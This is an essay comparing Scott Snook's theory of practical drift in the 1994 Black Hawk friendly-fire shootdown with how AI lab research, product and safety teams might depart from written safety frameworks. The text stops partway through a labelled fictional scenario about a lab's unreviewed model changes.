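# Practical drift: could AI lab teams part from their written safety policy as units did in the 1994 Black Hawk shootdown?

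## The 1994 shootdown and the question it raises for AI labs

Practical drift is the slow, steady separation of what an organization's units do from the written procedure that should coordinate them. Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organizational scholar, introduced the term in *Friendly Fire* (Princeton University Press, 2000), his book about two American fighter jets that shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994. Snook argued that every unit involved had settled into practices that seemed safe to its own members, and that these practices failed together on the morning the units had to rely on each other.

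Companies that build large AI models also split their work among teams, and several publish rules meant to coordinate those teams. Could the teams, each working safely by its own standards, deploy a model in a form that no one approved?

That outcome can be called a *deployment no one fully authorized*, because some team approved each part of what is in use but no one approved the whole. For example, a safety team might test a model in April and sign off on it as a chatbot. In May, a research team swaps in a slightly better version, believing that a small update needs no new tests. In June, a product team connects the chatbot to a web browser and to users' files, after checking that the new features work and that the April sign-off is on record. Each team can defend its own decision, but no one approved the combination users get in June, which is the newer model with access to a browser and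 their files. The term doesn't cover cases where an executive overrules the safety team, since somebody then did decide on the whole, or where a lab properly approves a release and turns out to be wrong about it.

That example is invented. The shootdown has a similar shape, and investigators took it apart almost minute by minute.

### The shootdown

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Iraqi army crushed a Kurdish revolt in northern Iraq, and more than half a million Kurds fled. The United States and 12 other countries began a relief effort, Operation Provide Comfort, and barred Iraqi aircraft from flying north of the 36th parallel. *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, describes how American, British, French and Turkish aircraft policed this no-fly zone, with as many as 30 to 40 fighters in a typical day's formation.

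Each day's flying began with an AWACS, the airborne radar and control aircraft that directed all coalition flights over northern Iraq. It circled over Turkey while its crew tracked friendly aircraft, identified unknown ones and warned of threats. F-15 fighters came next and swept the zone with radar for Iraqi aircraft before anyone else was supposed to go in. The Army's Black Hawk helicopters carried people and supplies to Kurdish villages for the Military Coordination Center, a liaison office headquartered in the Iraqi town of Zakhu. On paper, one air commander had tactical control over the AWACS, the fighters and the helicopters.

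The fullest timeline is the one by Eflein, in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations*, who draws on the report of the Air Force's accident board. Her clock runs three hours behind Turkish local time, so her 0722 is 10:22 on the ground at the air base. (Two newspapers, Stars and Stripes (1994) and The Virginian-Pilot (1994), printed chronologies from the investigation that run an hour later again, probably because they used Iraqi time. The minutes agree.)

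In Turkish time, the AWACS took off from Incirlik air base at 07:36. Its crew had arrived in Turkey three days earlier, and this was their first mission there. Two Black Hawks left Diyarbakir, also in Turkey, at 08:22. At 09:12 their pilots radioed the AWACS that they were crossing into Iraq, and six minutes later they landed at Zakhu. The fighters left Incirlik at 09:35 and reported entering Iraq at 10:20. Other accounts put the helicopters' crossing at 09:21 or 09:35, but by any of these times they were in the zone well before the fighters.

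At Zakhu the helicopters picked up American, British, French and Turkish officers, Kurdish representatives and a US political adviser. The Center was about to change commanders, and the outgoing staff wanted to introduce the new commander to Kurdish and United Nations representatives further south. The Black Hawks took off again at 09:54 and headed deeper into the zone than usual. Their pilots radioed their destinations to the AWACS.

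The F-15 pilots knew nothing of this. Bowron (1998) told a House subcommittee in *Operation Provide Comfort* that the day's flight schedule gave no flying times for the helicopters, only the words "as required." The helicopter crews were also on a different radio frequency from the fighters, so they heard none of what followed.

At 10:22 the lead F-15 pilot reported a low, slow aircraft on his radar. The AWACS controller for the zone answered "clean there," meaning his screen showed nothing at that spot. Both fighter pilots then tried to identify the contact using IFF (identification friend or foe), a system in which one military aircraft sends a coded query and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically replies with the matching code. One of the two codes they tried got no reply. With the other, the lead pilot got a friendly response for a moment, then nothing on two more attempts.

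About three minutes after the first call, the lead pilot reported the contact again, at 20 nautical miles. The controller answered "hits there," meaning he had a radar return. AWACS tapes show friendly IFF signals at the reported position by then. The correct word for those signals was "paints," according to Stars and Stripes, and hearing it could have told the pilots that they were approaching friendly aircraft.

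The fighters went down to look. The lead pilot flew past at about 450 knots (230 meters per second), reportedly 1,000 feet to the left of the first helicopter and 500 feet above it. The helicopter was in a valley, 120 to 200 feet off the ground. The lead pilot took it for a Hind, a Soviet-designed attack helicopter that Iraq flew, and asked his wingman to confirm. The Black Hawks were carrying external fuel tanks on mounts that resembled the Hind's weapon mounts. The wingman passed about 2,000 feet to the right of the second helicopter and radioed "tally two." He later said he meant only that he saw two helicopters, but the lead pilot took this as confirmation that they were Hinds. The AWACS controller radioed "copy Hinds."

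At about 10:29 the lead pilot announced that the fighters were engaged. At 10:30 he tried one more electronic query, got no reply, and fired a radar-guided missile from about four nautical miles, eight minutes after the first radar report. It destroyed the rear helicopter seven seconds later. The wingman shot down the other on the lead pilot's instruction. All 26 people aboard the helicopters died.

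### A clean record until then

Nothing in the operation's accident record had pointed to the shootdown. When the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, forwarded the accident board's report, he noted that crews had flown for over 1,000 days and more than 50,000 hours without a major accident. He added that the operation had a series of human, procedural and technical safeguards, and that they had failed.

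Flying 50,000 hours without a major accident was only weak evidence that the operation was safe. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, zero accidents in *n* hours is compatible (at 95% confidence) with a true accident rate of up to about 3/*n*. For 50,000 hours, that is one major accident every 16,700 hours. The operation flew about 50 hours a day, so its record could not rule out a rate of one major accident every eleven months or so. This calculation also assumes that the danger stayed constant over the three years, which is incompatible with a theory of gradual drift.

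Flight hours are also a poor unit for measuring the risk of this kind of accident. Such an accident could happen only when fighters met helicopters they did not know about, and nobody had been counting those encounters.

### What the investigators found

The Secretary of Defense ordered an investigation the same day, and an accident board finished within 42 days. In his opinion on the cause, the board's president, Major General James Andrus, attributed the shootdown to a "chain of events" that began far from the cockpit. The printed edition of GAO's congressional review, *Review of USAF Investigation of Fratricide Incident*, reproduces his opinion in full.

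The chain begins at the task force headquarters, which had failed to give its component organizations clear guidance. The components therefore did not properly understand who was responsible for what, and they never fully integrated the helicopters with other flight operations. Neither the task force staff nor the air staff asked for or received timely details of planned helicopter flights. Training in the rules of engagement (the rules on when a pilot may open fire) was inconsistent, and some aircrews came away with an oversimplified version. The AWACS mission crew commander had flown one sortie in the previous three months and was not currently qualified under Air Force regulations. His controllers had no clear idea of their responsibilities to the helicopters, and did not routinely monitor them or tell other aircraft about them. The two pilots come at the end of the chain. They each made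 a single pass, so fast and so distant that they were unlikely to make out the helicopters' markings, and the wingman did not speak up when he could not identify the aircraft.

GAO later found that this account was mostly sound but had some flaws. Andrus had blamed the missing IFF reply on the helicopters, whose transponders were set to the code for use outside the zone. A later Air Force analysis could not establish the cause, but it indicated that in certain query sequences the fighters should have received a reply whatever code the helicopters had set. The Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS who represented the air commander's staff, had the authority to call off an attack, though the board had accepted testimony that he did not. The pilots were required to report an unidentified aircraft to him but did not, which several officials attributed to poor discipline among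 the F-15 pilots rather than to confusion.

The second correction matters for the comparison with AI labs. The operation did have someone with the authority to stop the engagement. He was aboard the aircraft that was talking to the fighters, but the decision was made without him. An outsider who sees such a person on an organization chart learns very little about whether anyone will consult him in the eight minutes when it matters.

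The military never agreed on how deep the causes ran. An official who had taken part in the disciplinary investigation counted over 130 separate mistakes. A special Air Force task force, after more than 30,000 hours of work, named just two breakdowns in the performance of individual crews: the AWACS crew did not provide an accurate picture of the air, and the F-15 pilots misidentified their target. It concluded that the incident did not point to a larger problem in the Air Force. If that is right, the case teaches others little beyond the need for better crews. But the first fixes suggest that the problem went beyond two crews. Within 24 hours, commanders added helicopter flight times to the daily schedule and spelled out more of the AWACS's responsibilities. Another early measure gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters. These were simple improvements to coordination between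 units that no one had made in the previous three years.

### How the cases against 14 officers ended

The Air Force investigated 14 officers under military law. It court-martialed one, Captain Jim Wang, the senior director who supervised the controllers on the AWACS, and the court acquitted him. Another officer received a letter of reprimand as nonjudicial punishment. Nine received administrative letters of reprimand, admonition or counseling, and three faced no adverse action.

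In each case, the legal reasoning placed someone else's decision between the officer under review and the 26 deaths. The officer who examined the AWACS cases thought some of the crew could be charged with negligent homicide, but he advised against it because the pilots' misidentification of the helicopters was an "independent, unforeseeable, intervening act." The wingman was charged with negligent homicide. The officer who examined his case recommended dismissing the charge because the lead pilot had probably announced the attack before the wingman answered, and so had relieved him of the duty to identify the helicopters himself. The lead pilot received a letter of reprimand, and Andrus had described him as "acting within the specified" rules of engagement. Eflein is less sure, because those rules required a positive identification and the pilots' passes were arguably too poor to count as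 one.

The lenient outcome is weak evidence that the fault lay between the units, because it could also have resulted from the Air Force's reluctance to punish its own people. GAO found no evidence of improper influence by commanders, but it could not rule it out because the Department of Defense refused to let it interview the officers who had made the decisions. The Air Force Chief of Staff thought that some personnel files were too favorable. In August 1995 he placed critical letters in the records of seven people, barred both pilots from flying duty for three years, and disqualified three members of the AWACS crew from controlling aircraft for at least three years.

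### What to know about AI labs

A frontier AI lab, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the most capable general-purpose models and sells access to them. Its *research teams* design and train the models, producing a series of saved versions, each slightly different from the last. *Product teams* turn one of these versions into something people can use, such as a chat application or an agent that operates a computer. They add standing instructions, tools and filters, any of which can change what the model does. *Safety teams* test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a network, and design safeguards against misuse. The borders between these teams vary by company, and some people work across them.

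A *safety framework* is a company's published policy on which model capabilities require which tests and safeguards. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in its 2025 comparison, and others may have published one since. The framework is a lab's closest equivalent to the written orders of Operation Provide Comfort, because it applies to every team and lets each one predict what the others will do.

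When a lab releases a model, it usually publishes a *system card* (some labs say *model card*), a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card covers particular versions under particular test conditions, so a reader has to check whether those match what the lab actually put on sale. *Release approval* is the formal decision, by whichever person or body the lab's policy names, that a model may be put to use. The coalition over Iraq had no close equivalent, since nobody approved each day's flying as a whole. A lab that does formally approve its releases has at least one safeguard that the coalition lacked.

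Finally, "use" can include use inside the lab before public release. Staff often work with a model weeks or months before customers see it, to write code or run experiments, and sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers will get. A public release has a date, and usually a system card and an announcement, but internal use can start with a few researchers and spread from team to team, with more computers and permissions each time. There may be no single day when anyone has to ask whether the whole arrangement has been approved.

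## How practical drift works

Daily work can also depart from the written rules gradually, without anyone deciding that it should. Snook explains this by two things that change over time: how much an organization's units rely on each other, and whether the people in them act on the written rules or on the demands of the task in front of them. He combined the two into a four-stage cycle that ends in an accident and then starts again.

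### Coupling and the logic of action

*Coupling* is how quickly and directly one unit's actions affect another. It is loose when units rarely interact, and tight when they depend on each other immediately and have no slack to absorb a mistake. On an ordinary day over northern Iraq, the Army helicopters and the Air Force fighters were loosely coupled. The Black Hawks flew low and mostly stayed near the edge of the no-fly zone, while the F-15s patrolled far above them. An F-15 pilot could know nothing about the day's helicopter flights and still finish his patrol without trouble.

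Snook owed much of this idea to Charles Perrow, a Yale sociologist. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that some technologies will have catastrophic accidents however well people run them. The parts of these systems, such as nuclear plants, interact in ways nobody can foresee, and are so tightly coupled that one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. A university is complicated too, but its departments are loosely coupled, so a problem in one rarely spreads. Perrow treated coupling as a more or less fixed property of a system. Snook argued that it changes with the situation, so the same units could be loosely coupled for three years and then tightly coupled for eight minutes. Princeton University Press sums up his conclusion on its page for *Friendly Fire* as a "normal accident in a highly reliable organization," which combines Perrow's term with one from high-reliability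 theory, a more optimistic school.

Snook called his other dimension the *logic of action*, meaning the scripts and habits people fall back on when they decide what to do. Sometimes they follow a *global rule*, a written procedure that applies to every unit. At other times they do what the task at hand calls for, and over months this produces a *local practice*, a way of working fitted to one unit's own tasks. Neither is better in general. Following the global rule makes a unit predictable to outsiders, which matters a great deal if they depend on it, while local practice usually gets the work done with less waste.

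### The four stages

Leemann's column for safety managers, *Practical drift and writing safety rules* (2011), goes through Snook's chapter on the theory, citing it page by page. Bisbey's honors thesis in psychology, *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (2014), covers the same material. Both give the stages the same names and order.

| Stage | Coupling | People act by | Does the behavior fit the situation? |
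|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight, as the planners imagine it | The rules | Yes |
| Engineered | Loose | The rules | No, the rules demand more than the day needs |
| Applied | Loose | The task | Yes |
| Failed | Tight | The task | No, units now need each other to follow the rules |

In the designed stage, the rules exist only on paper. Planners imagine the organization's worst possible day, when every unit depends on every other, and write procedures for it. As Leemann points out, they also don't want an accident traced to a gap in their procedures. No one reprimands them for a rule that wastes ten minutes a day, so the rules tend to be long.

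Then the organization starts work, which is the engineered stage. People follow the rules, at first partly because they fear punishment, but the worst case doesn't happen. A crew might make the same radio call forty times and find that it never changes what anybody does. The call might be pointless, or it might matter on one rare day, and the crew can't tell which from forty quiet days. As people gain experience, more of the procedure seems unnecessary to them. Bisbey describes the strain this puts on staff, who have to satisfy both the procedure and the situation when the two require different things.

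In the applied stage, when the rules conflict with the task, people put the task first, and nobody has to announce this. Newcomers learn a job by asking a colleague instead of looking it up, so they learn the shortened procedure. Each uneventful day then makes it harder to persuade anyone that the full procedure is worth the effort. The local practice suits the situation better than the rules do at this stage, so Snook did not attribute the drift to laziness. Nothing pushes people back toward the rules, and the stage can last for years. People in the unit may hardly think of what they do as a departure from the rules. This differs from what the sociologist Diane Vaughan called normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept a departure from its safety standard that it knows about.

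According to Snook, people in the applied stage go on assuming that other units follow the original rules, even though they know that they themselves don't. This may happen because they see their own unit's shortcuts every day but would see another unit's only if they worked closely with it. Under loose coupling they hardly ever do, so they rely on the rulebook they share. They could infer from their own unit's shortcuts that other units probably take them too, but they may not, because they know the good reasons for their own exceptions and have never heard the other units' reasons.

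The failed stage begins when a rare event suddenly makes the units depend on each other. Each unit has to act on a guess about what the others are doing, and it guesses by assuming they are following the rules. The planners wrote the rules for this kind of event, but by now people are out of practice at following them. While the units were loosely coupled, their shortcuts were harmless and went unnoticed, so the units now discover them all at once.

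### What had drifted by April 1994

*The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model* has the most useful list of the operation's actual practices. Leveson, Allen and Storey are critics of Snook and prefer to explain the shootdown by missing controls, but they record the units' practices in detail.

The Army helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that they had an official exception to the written order that fighters sweep the zone before other aircraft entered. The helicopter crews knew about the exception, but nobody had told the F-15 pilots or the AWACS crews. The F-15 pilots' orders implied that no coalition aircraft had entered before them, so they logically concluded that anything already flying there did not belong to the coalition.

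Inside the zone, coalition aircraft had to change one of their identification codes from 42, that day's code for flights in Turkey, to 52. The F-15 pilots did so, but the Black Hawk crews stayed on 42 because they did not know the zone had its own code. The lead F-15 pilot's queries for code 52 therefore found no match.

The helicopters also stayed on the en route radio frequency inside the zone, although the rule was to change to another. The task force commander testified that he had heard this described in a briefing as a safety measure, because the helicopters lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The orders required F-15 pilots to switch out of anti-jamming mode to talk to several other types of aircraft that lacked the technology, but the Black Hawk was not on the list. A helicopter crew that followed the rule and changed frequency would still not have been able to talk to the fighters.

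The AWACS had one controller for aircraft on their way to the zone and another for aircraft inside it. The enroute controller normally handed each aircraft over at the boundary, but he kept control of the helicopters. They usually stayed near the border and soon left, so AWACS crews had probably decided that two handovers per trip were not worth the trouble, and they had no written guidance on helicopters requiring the handovers. Snook attributed the missing handover to a broken computer terminal, which interfered with communication between the two controllers. Leveson and colleagues reply that crews did not hand helicopters over even when the two controllers sat in their usual places side by side. If they are right, the missing handover is a better example of practical drift than Snook's explanation suggests.

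The habit left the helicopters with a controller who expected them to stay near the boundary. When their pilots took off from Zakhu and gave their destination by its code name, Lima, he did not know which town that was and did not look it up. He looked for the list of code names only after the shootdown, and found it in another section of his aircraft. He would presumably have kept it closer if controllers had often needed it.

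The helicopters then flew into the mountains, their signals faded, and the AWACS crew removed their symbol from the radar screens. Commanders on the ground were watching the same picture live, and the senior director said at his court-martial that the crew did not want to show them a helicopter in the wrong place. His explanation deserves some caution because he was defending himself against a criminal charge, but it is a good example of acting by the task at hand. Removing a doubtful symbol made the picture more accurate for the commanders, but it also removed the last visual reminder that friendly helicopters were in the zone.

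The operation's F-16 pilots received details of helicopter flights, but its F-15 pilots did not. The Army's missions changed with each day's needs. Its weekly schedules were too incomplete for the Air Force to plan with, and its daily reports came too late for the next day's flight orders. The helicopter detachment had also sent nobody to the weekly scheduling meeting for three or four months. The head of an F-16 squadron made a special effort to get the information anyway, because his pilots sometimes flew low enough to meet the helicopters. F-15s never flew missions like that, and the leader of their squadron did not make the same effort.

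The F-16 squadron's initiative in including helicopter schedules in its briefings misled the task force commander into thinking the whole operation was better coordinated than it was. He was an active F-16 pilot and attended those briefings, where he saw the schedules and assumed that every squadron was getting them.

The operation's leaders knew that practice over Iraq kept moving away from what AWACS crews learned at home. On each new crew's first flight in Turkey, they sent along experienced staff to explain how things were really done. On the morning of the shootdown, one of these experts was taking a break in the galley, and another read a book and napped in the rest area. They might not have helped even if they had been alert, because their job was to teach newcomers the local practice, which included not handing over the helicopters.

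The handover habit and the missed meetings fit Snook's definition of drift well. The identification code fits only partly, because a crew that has never heard of a rule has not exactly drifted away from it. The early entry and the radio frequency hardly fit, since people with authority had approved them and then failed to tell the other units. It is also unclear how slowly and steadily the practices developed, because only the missed meetings have even a rough starting date. Leveson and her colleagues say only that the handover habit had "probably" evolved over time.

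Still, the last step of Snook's theory works the same way however practice came to differ from the written rules. The F-15 pilots predicted what the helicopters would do from rules that the crews did not follow. The prediction was wrong whether a rule had fallen out of use, the crews had never learned it, or a commander had waived it.

### Why a shortcut looks safe from inside one unit

To see how large the error can get, suppose an organization has five independent safeguards, each run by a different unit. Each safeguard misses 5% of dangerous errors when its unit carries it out, but each unit does so only half the time. A skipped safeguard misses everything, so each safeguard's average miss rate is 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.525.

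Suppose the members of one unit are deciding whether to skip their own check today. They believe that the other four units follow the rules, which would make the chance of an error getting past all four 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000. The true chance is 0.525⁴, or about 1 in 13. They know how good each check is, but they underestimate the risk by a factor of roughly 12,000 because they overestimate how often the other units carry out their checks.

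The same mistake makes the unit's own check look worthless. Doing the check would cut the risk from about 1 in 13 to about 1 in 260, but the unit's members think it would cut the risk from 1 in 160,000 to 1 in 3.2 million, which hardly seems worth ten minutes. If every unit's members knew what the other units were doing, they would have a strong reason to do their own check. Their false belief about the other units' compliance helps keep their own compliance low.

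People are slow to learn from experience that this belief is wrong. Suppose that a dangerous error occurs only once in 100 days, and that the unit always skips its check. Over 1,000 days, about ten errors will occur, each with a 1 in 13 chance of getting past the other units. The chance that they catch all ten is about 45%. Such an organization could easily go three years without an accident, as Operation Provide Comfort did.

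The example is too optimistic, at least for an organization like Operation Provide Comfort, because it assumes that units skip their checks independently. If they all tend to skip them in the same cases, the safeguards fail together. In the extreme case, where nobody does any check on half of all occasions, an error gets past the other four safeguards about half the time instead of 1 time in 13. The safeguards in 1994 tended to fail together because each had acquired its own exception for Army helicopters, though they would have caught a stray fighter or transport plane.

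### How much support the theory has

Snook developed the theory from the shootdown, so the shootdown can't also serve as a test of it. For a long time, others did little to test it either. Bisbey reviewed the literature twenty years after the accident and reported a lack of direct empirical research on practical drift. She wrote that people had learned what they knew about it by reacting to accidents.

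Drift may be nearly everywhere, which seriously weakens it as an explanation for accidents. An article from the Flight Safety Foundation describes it as inevitable in everyday operations. If that is true, investigators will find drift behind almost any accident, but they would also find it in almost any organization that has had no accident. Finding drift after an accident is therefore weak evidence that drift caused it. Snook is less exposed to this objection because he did not claim that drift causes accidents by itself. He thought it took both drift and sudden tight coupling. If he was right, accidents should cluster in the moments when units that normally ignore each other have to cooperate, which can at least be tested.

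The Flight Safety Foundation article also uses the term more broadly than Snook did. It describes a line from doing everything by the book to having an accident. An organization can drift along it in either direction and move a long way in a short time. In this model, danger grows as people get further from the book. In Snook's view, a unit could be very far from the book and still be safe for years if nobody else had to rely on it, while a small departure could be deadly if it broke a rule that another unit relied on.

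Some specialists criticize the theory. In *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*, a post to a system safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" and says that Leveson shared this view. He also accuses Snook of taking his central idea from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen without credit. Rasmussen wrote in 1997 about a "migration to the boundary," in which people in complex organizations adjust their tasks to make them easier, or sometimes to make them possible at all. He thought this happened almost invariably.

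A short post is weak evidence for a charge of uncredited borrowing. Whoever deserves the credit, Rasmussen was describing how people work in general, not explaining this one shootdown, so his observation supports the part of Snook's theory that says people move away from written procedures under the pressure of ordinary work. It does not support the claim that each unit keeps trusting the others to follow the procedures. In Snook's account, that trust turned a collection of shortcuts into a disaster, but the evidence for this claim is still mostly the shootdown he started from.

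### The 123 corrective actions

After the shootdown, the Secretary of Defense received a report of 123 corrective actions. Snook doubted that more rules would cure drift. "The tighter the rules," he wrote, "the greater the potential for sizable practical drift." In his account, an accident alarms the people in charge, who then concentrate on preventing the same accident. They tighten the procedures and close each gap the investigators found, which returns the organization to the designed stage with a longer rulebook. When quiet days return, the longer rulebook fits the work even worse than the old one did, and people have more rules to drop.

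Snook may be right, but only if new rules make people less willing to follow the old ones, which he did not measure. In the example with five safeguards, suppose that managers add a sixth, and that its unit also carries it out half the time. A unit that skips its own check now has five others behind it instead of four. If nothing else changes, the chance that an error gets past them falls from about 1 in 13 to about 1 in 25, so even a rule that people follow half the time is worth having. But if the extra work makes every unit a little more impatient, and compliance drops from 50% to 40% across all six checks, the chance rises to about 1 in 11. The sixth safeguard does more harm than good if compliance falls below about 42%.

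The corrective actions also differed in how much continuing effort they required. Once the Black Hawks had radios that could reach the fighters, the equipment stayed in the aircraft however diligent people were. But someone had to collect helicopter flight times for the daily schedule every day, and on nearly every day no fighter pilot would need them. By Snook's reasoning, the radios should have lasted better than the practice of listing flight times.

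His two interpreters draw practical advice from this. Bisbey argues that planners should not make teams rely on each other where the work doesn't require it, because the teams will eventually drop the extra effort. Leemann tells safety managers to stop writing procedures for the worst case, watch people work, and let them help design the procedures. Leemann's approach would probably produce rules that people follow, but the people doing the work know mostly about days when little goes wrong. If someone had asked the AWACS crews in 1993 which step to cut, they might well have suggested the helicopter handover.

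## The view that lab teams can drift apart in the same way

Nobody seems to have published a study applying Snook's theory to the teams inside an AI lab. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) come closest in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*. They use practical drift to help explain accidents with AI applications, but they write about the systems that use AI, not the company that trained it. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) applies the term to civil aviation, where software that adapts itself could slowly take an operation past the level of risk originally approved.

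*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest argument about the labs themselves. It builds on the work of Diane Vaughan and of Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who described how organizations drift into failure through small steps that each seem reasonable. It does not mention Snook, so anyone arguing that labs fit his pattern has to borrow from a related theory, which calls for different remedies from Snook's.

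### Vaughan's drift and Snook's

Vaughan developed her theory from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. For years, engineers had found erosion on the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets. They documented it openly, and each safe flight made them more confident that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance *normalization of deviance*. It can happen without recklessness. Barkett and colleagues stress that the people who authorized *Challenger*'s last launch sincerely believed it was safe.

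Vaughan's theory describes a single community that can see its departure from the rules and persuades itself to accept it, while Snook's describes several units that depart from the rules in ways the other units can't see.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the accident would have happened if everyone had talked to each other in time. The night before *Challenger*'s launch, engineers from the contractor Morton Thiokol argued in a teleconference with NASA that the cold could make the seals fail, but managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven astronauts. Over Iraq, a single sentence about the two Army helicopters in the valley would probably have saved 26 people, but nobody said it in time.

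The two kinds of drift would also leave different records. An investigator should find many documented anomalies after Vaughan's kind, each with a signed reason for accepting it. With Snook's kind, every unit's records might look fine, but none would describe the whole system.

The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, point out that only some people, scattered across NASA and its contractors, knew about the O-ring risk. Vaughan used the term *structural secrecy* for the way information gets lost through the division of labor and the chain of reporting, without anyone hiding it. Her theory comes closest to Snook's here, but structural secrecy concerns information that one part of the organization has and another needs. In Snook's theory there may be no warning to pass on, because each unit thinks its own shortcut is harmless.

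### Four mechanisms, and which theory each supports

Barkett and colleagues compare *Challenger* with the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They take four mechanisms from the literature on such failures and argue that all four now operate at AI labs.

One similarity is production pressure. NASA's launch schedule had slipped several times, and by 1986 an engineer who wanted to stop a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think competition among labs, and between the United States and China, has shifted the burden of proof in the same way, so that a test that might delay a release looks like a nuisance. This mostly supports Vaughan's theory, because people can argue over the burden of proof only if they already know about the risk. Pressure also gives each team a reason to shorten its own procedures, which is how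 Snook's drift begins. But his theory doesn't require competition, since the AWACS crews had no competitors and still stopped handing over the helicopters.

Past success can give false assurance, which fits both theories equally well. When a lab releases a model and nothing terrible happens, staff may take this as evidence that the model was safe and the tests were good enough. NASA engineers reasoned this way about a flaw they could see, while units in Snook's account do so about steps they have stopped taking.

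Structural secrecy is the mechanism that should help Snook's case most. Safety teams, product teams and executives have different incentives and different information, so a safety researcher's concern may never reach the people who decide on a release. But Barkett and colleagues' main evidence is a series of public resignations by safety researchers, who said their employers put products first. Researchers who resign over the product side's actions evidently know about them. The resignations fit better with a rival explanation, that leaders heard the warnings and went ahead anyway.

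The fourth mechanism, erosion of independent oversight, doesn't favor either theory. Boeing employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX on behalf of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). AI labs similarly write their own safety frameworks, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. An outside inspector might notice a standard that has slipped, or two teams working from different assumptions, so the lack of one makes both kinds of drift harder to catch. The word "erosion" doesn't quite fit the labs, though, because they never had a regulator like the FAA.

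Barkett and colleagues also argue more broadly that an organization can comply fully with every safety process and still cause a catastrophe, because normalization works through following rules rather than breaking them. This conflicts with Snook's theory, in which units stop following the rules. An auditor who compared a lab's daily work with its framework might therefore catch the drift that Snook described, but would find no violations at the kind of lab that worries Barkett and colleagues.

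They acknowledge that they can prove little, because resignations and revised safety policies are consistent both with normalization and with organizations learning under difficult conditions. As a partial test, they suggest checking whether labs revise their policies after new safety findings or after competitors' moves. They concede that an engineer can measure an O-ring's erosion, whereas it is often unclear whether an AI model's odd behavior is a warning sign at all. They also accept that people at AI labs are much more aware of these risks than people at NASA or Boeing were at a comparable stage. They describe their contribution as mainly conceptual.

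The choice of cases is another weakness. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that all three ended in disaster, so they can't show how often organizations with the same four mechanisms avoid disaster. The paper also cites a review of 33 studies that found normalization in all five industries it covered, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the reviewers had searched for studies of normalization.

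### How well labs match Snook's terms

A safety framework corresponds to what Snook called a global rule. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies' frameworks share elements such as capability thresholds (the abilities at which a model would pose a severe risk), security for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and safeguards for deployment. Snook's units correspond to the research, product and safety teams, the security team that guards the weights, and the outside evaluators who test the models.

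The groups involved in a launch can mostly ignore each other on an ordinary day. Researchers train the next version of the model, and product staff fix problems that customers report. At a launch, the safety of what customers get depends on all of the groups at once. The safety team's results hold only if the version researchers gave them is the one that goes on sale, and they may also depend on product staff leaving the safeguards on. The outside evaluators' results hold only if the version they tested weeks earlier behaves like the final one.

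Two other things make the comparison plausible. Labs write their frameworks with catastrophes in mind, but most changes to a model are small and harmless, so full reviews can come to seem unnecessary, as the longer procedures did to Snook's units. Versions of a model can also be hard to tell apart, because they can share a product name and answer most questions the same way. An F-15 pilot who flew close enough could have read a helicopter's markings, but lab staff have to rely on records to know which version is running and with what safeguards.

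Williams and Yampolskiy describe the drift slightly differently, and their version may suit labs better. In their account, an organization starts out tightly coupled, and people loosen the coupling by making their own work more efficient. A lab might begin as a small group in which the safety researchers see every new version of a model. As the lab grows, they might see only the important versions, and later only the ones that someone else considers important.

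The match is poor in other respects. The labs' rules are young and change every year or two, so practice has little time to drift away from them. OpenAI published its first framework in 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. When METR made its comparison, Anthropic's policy was at version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's at version 3.0, and the labs may have replaced these since. But a rewrite can open the same gap in a day if one team follows the new text and another still follows the version it learned.

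Labs have also published little, if anything, about rehearsing a launch with all their teams. Williams and Yampolskiy list continuous training, often through simulation, among the habits of organizations that avoid accidents for long periods. Snook's units had fallen out of practice at following the rules together. Lab teams may never have practiced doing so, which is arguably worse but would not count as drift.

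The launch is the weakest part of the comparison. The units over Iraq had eight minutes, whereas a lab can delay a launch for a week and can usually withdraw a model afterwards, unless it has published the weights. Labs also launch models often, so their teams get regular chances to discover each other's shortcuts. If Snook's theory applies to labs at all, it should apply most to small updates released without a meeting and least to a flagship launch that executives are watching. A small update can make the teams depend on each other just as much, without anyone noticing.

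*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that anyone who applies Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment has to describe the interactions involved. The same should apply to Snook's theory. Labs rarely publish enough about their internal decisions for outsiders to do this with a real release, so the example below is hypothetical.

### A constructed scenario

The lab in this scenario and all the numbers are fictional. The lab's framework allows a model on sale to give useful answers to at most 1% of a fixed set of requests for help breaking into computer networks. It also requires staff to submit every change to a model or its safeguards for review by the safety team.

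For a year, everyone sent every change to the safety team for review. Each review took a week, and the safety team approved all 30 changes it received. Then the platform team, which runs the filter that blocks dangerous answers, started checking small changes itself against the safety team's latest results. Separately, the research team started running a short version of the safety tests on small updates. Each team assumed the other still sent everything for review.

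In March, the safety team tests an early checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training). Without the filter, the checkpoint gives useful answers to 0.8% of the hacking requests. The filter blocks 95% of those answers, which cuts the rate to 0.04%. The release committee approves this version assuming the filter is on, and the lab puts it on sale.

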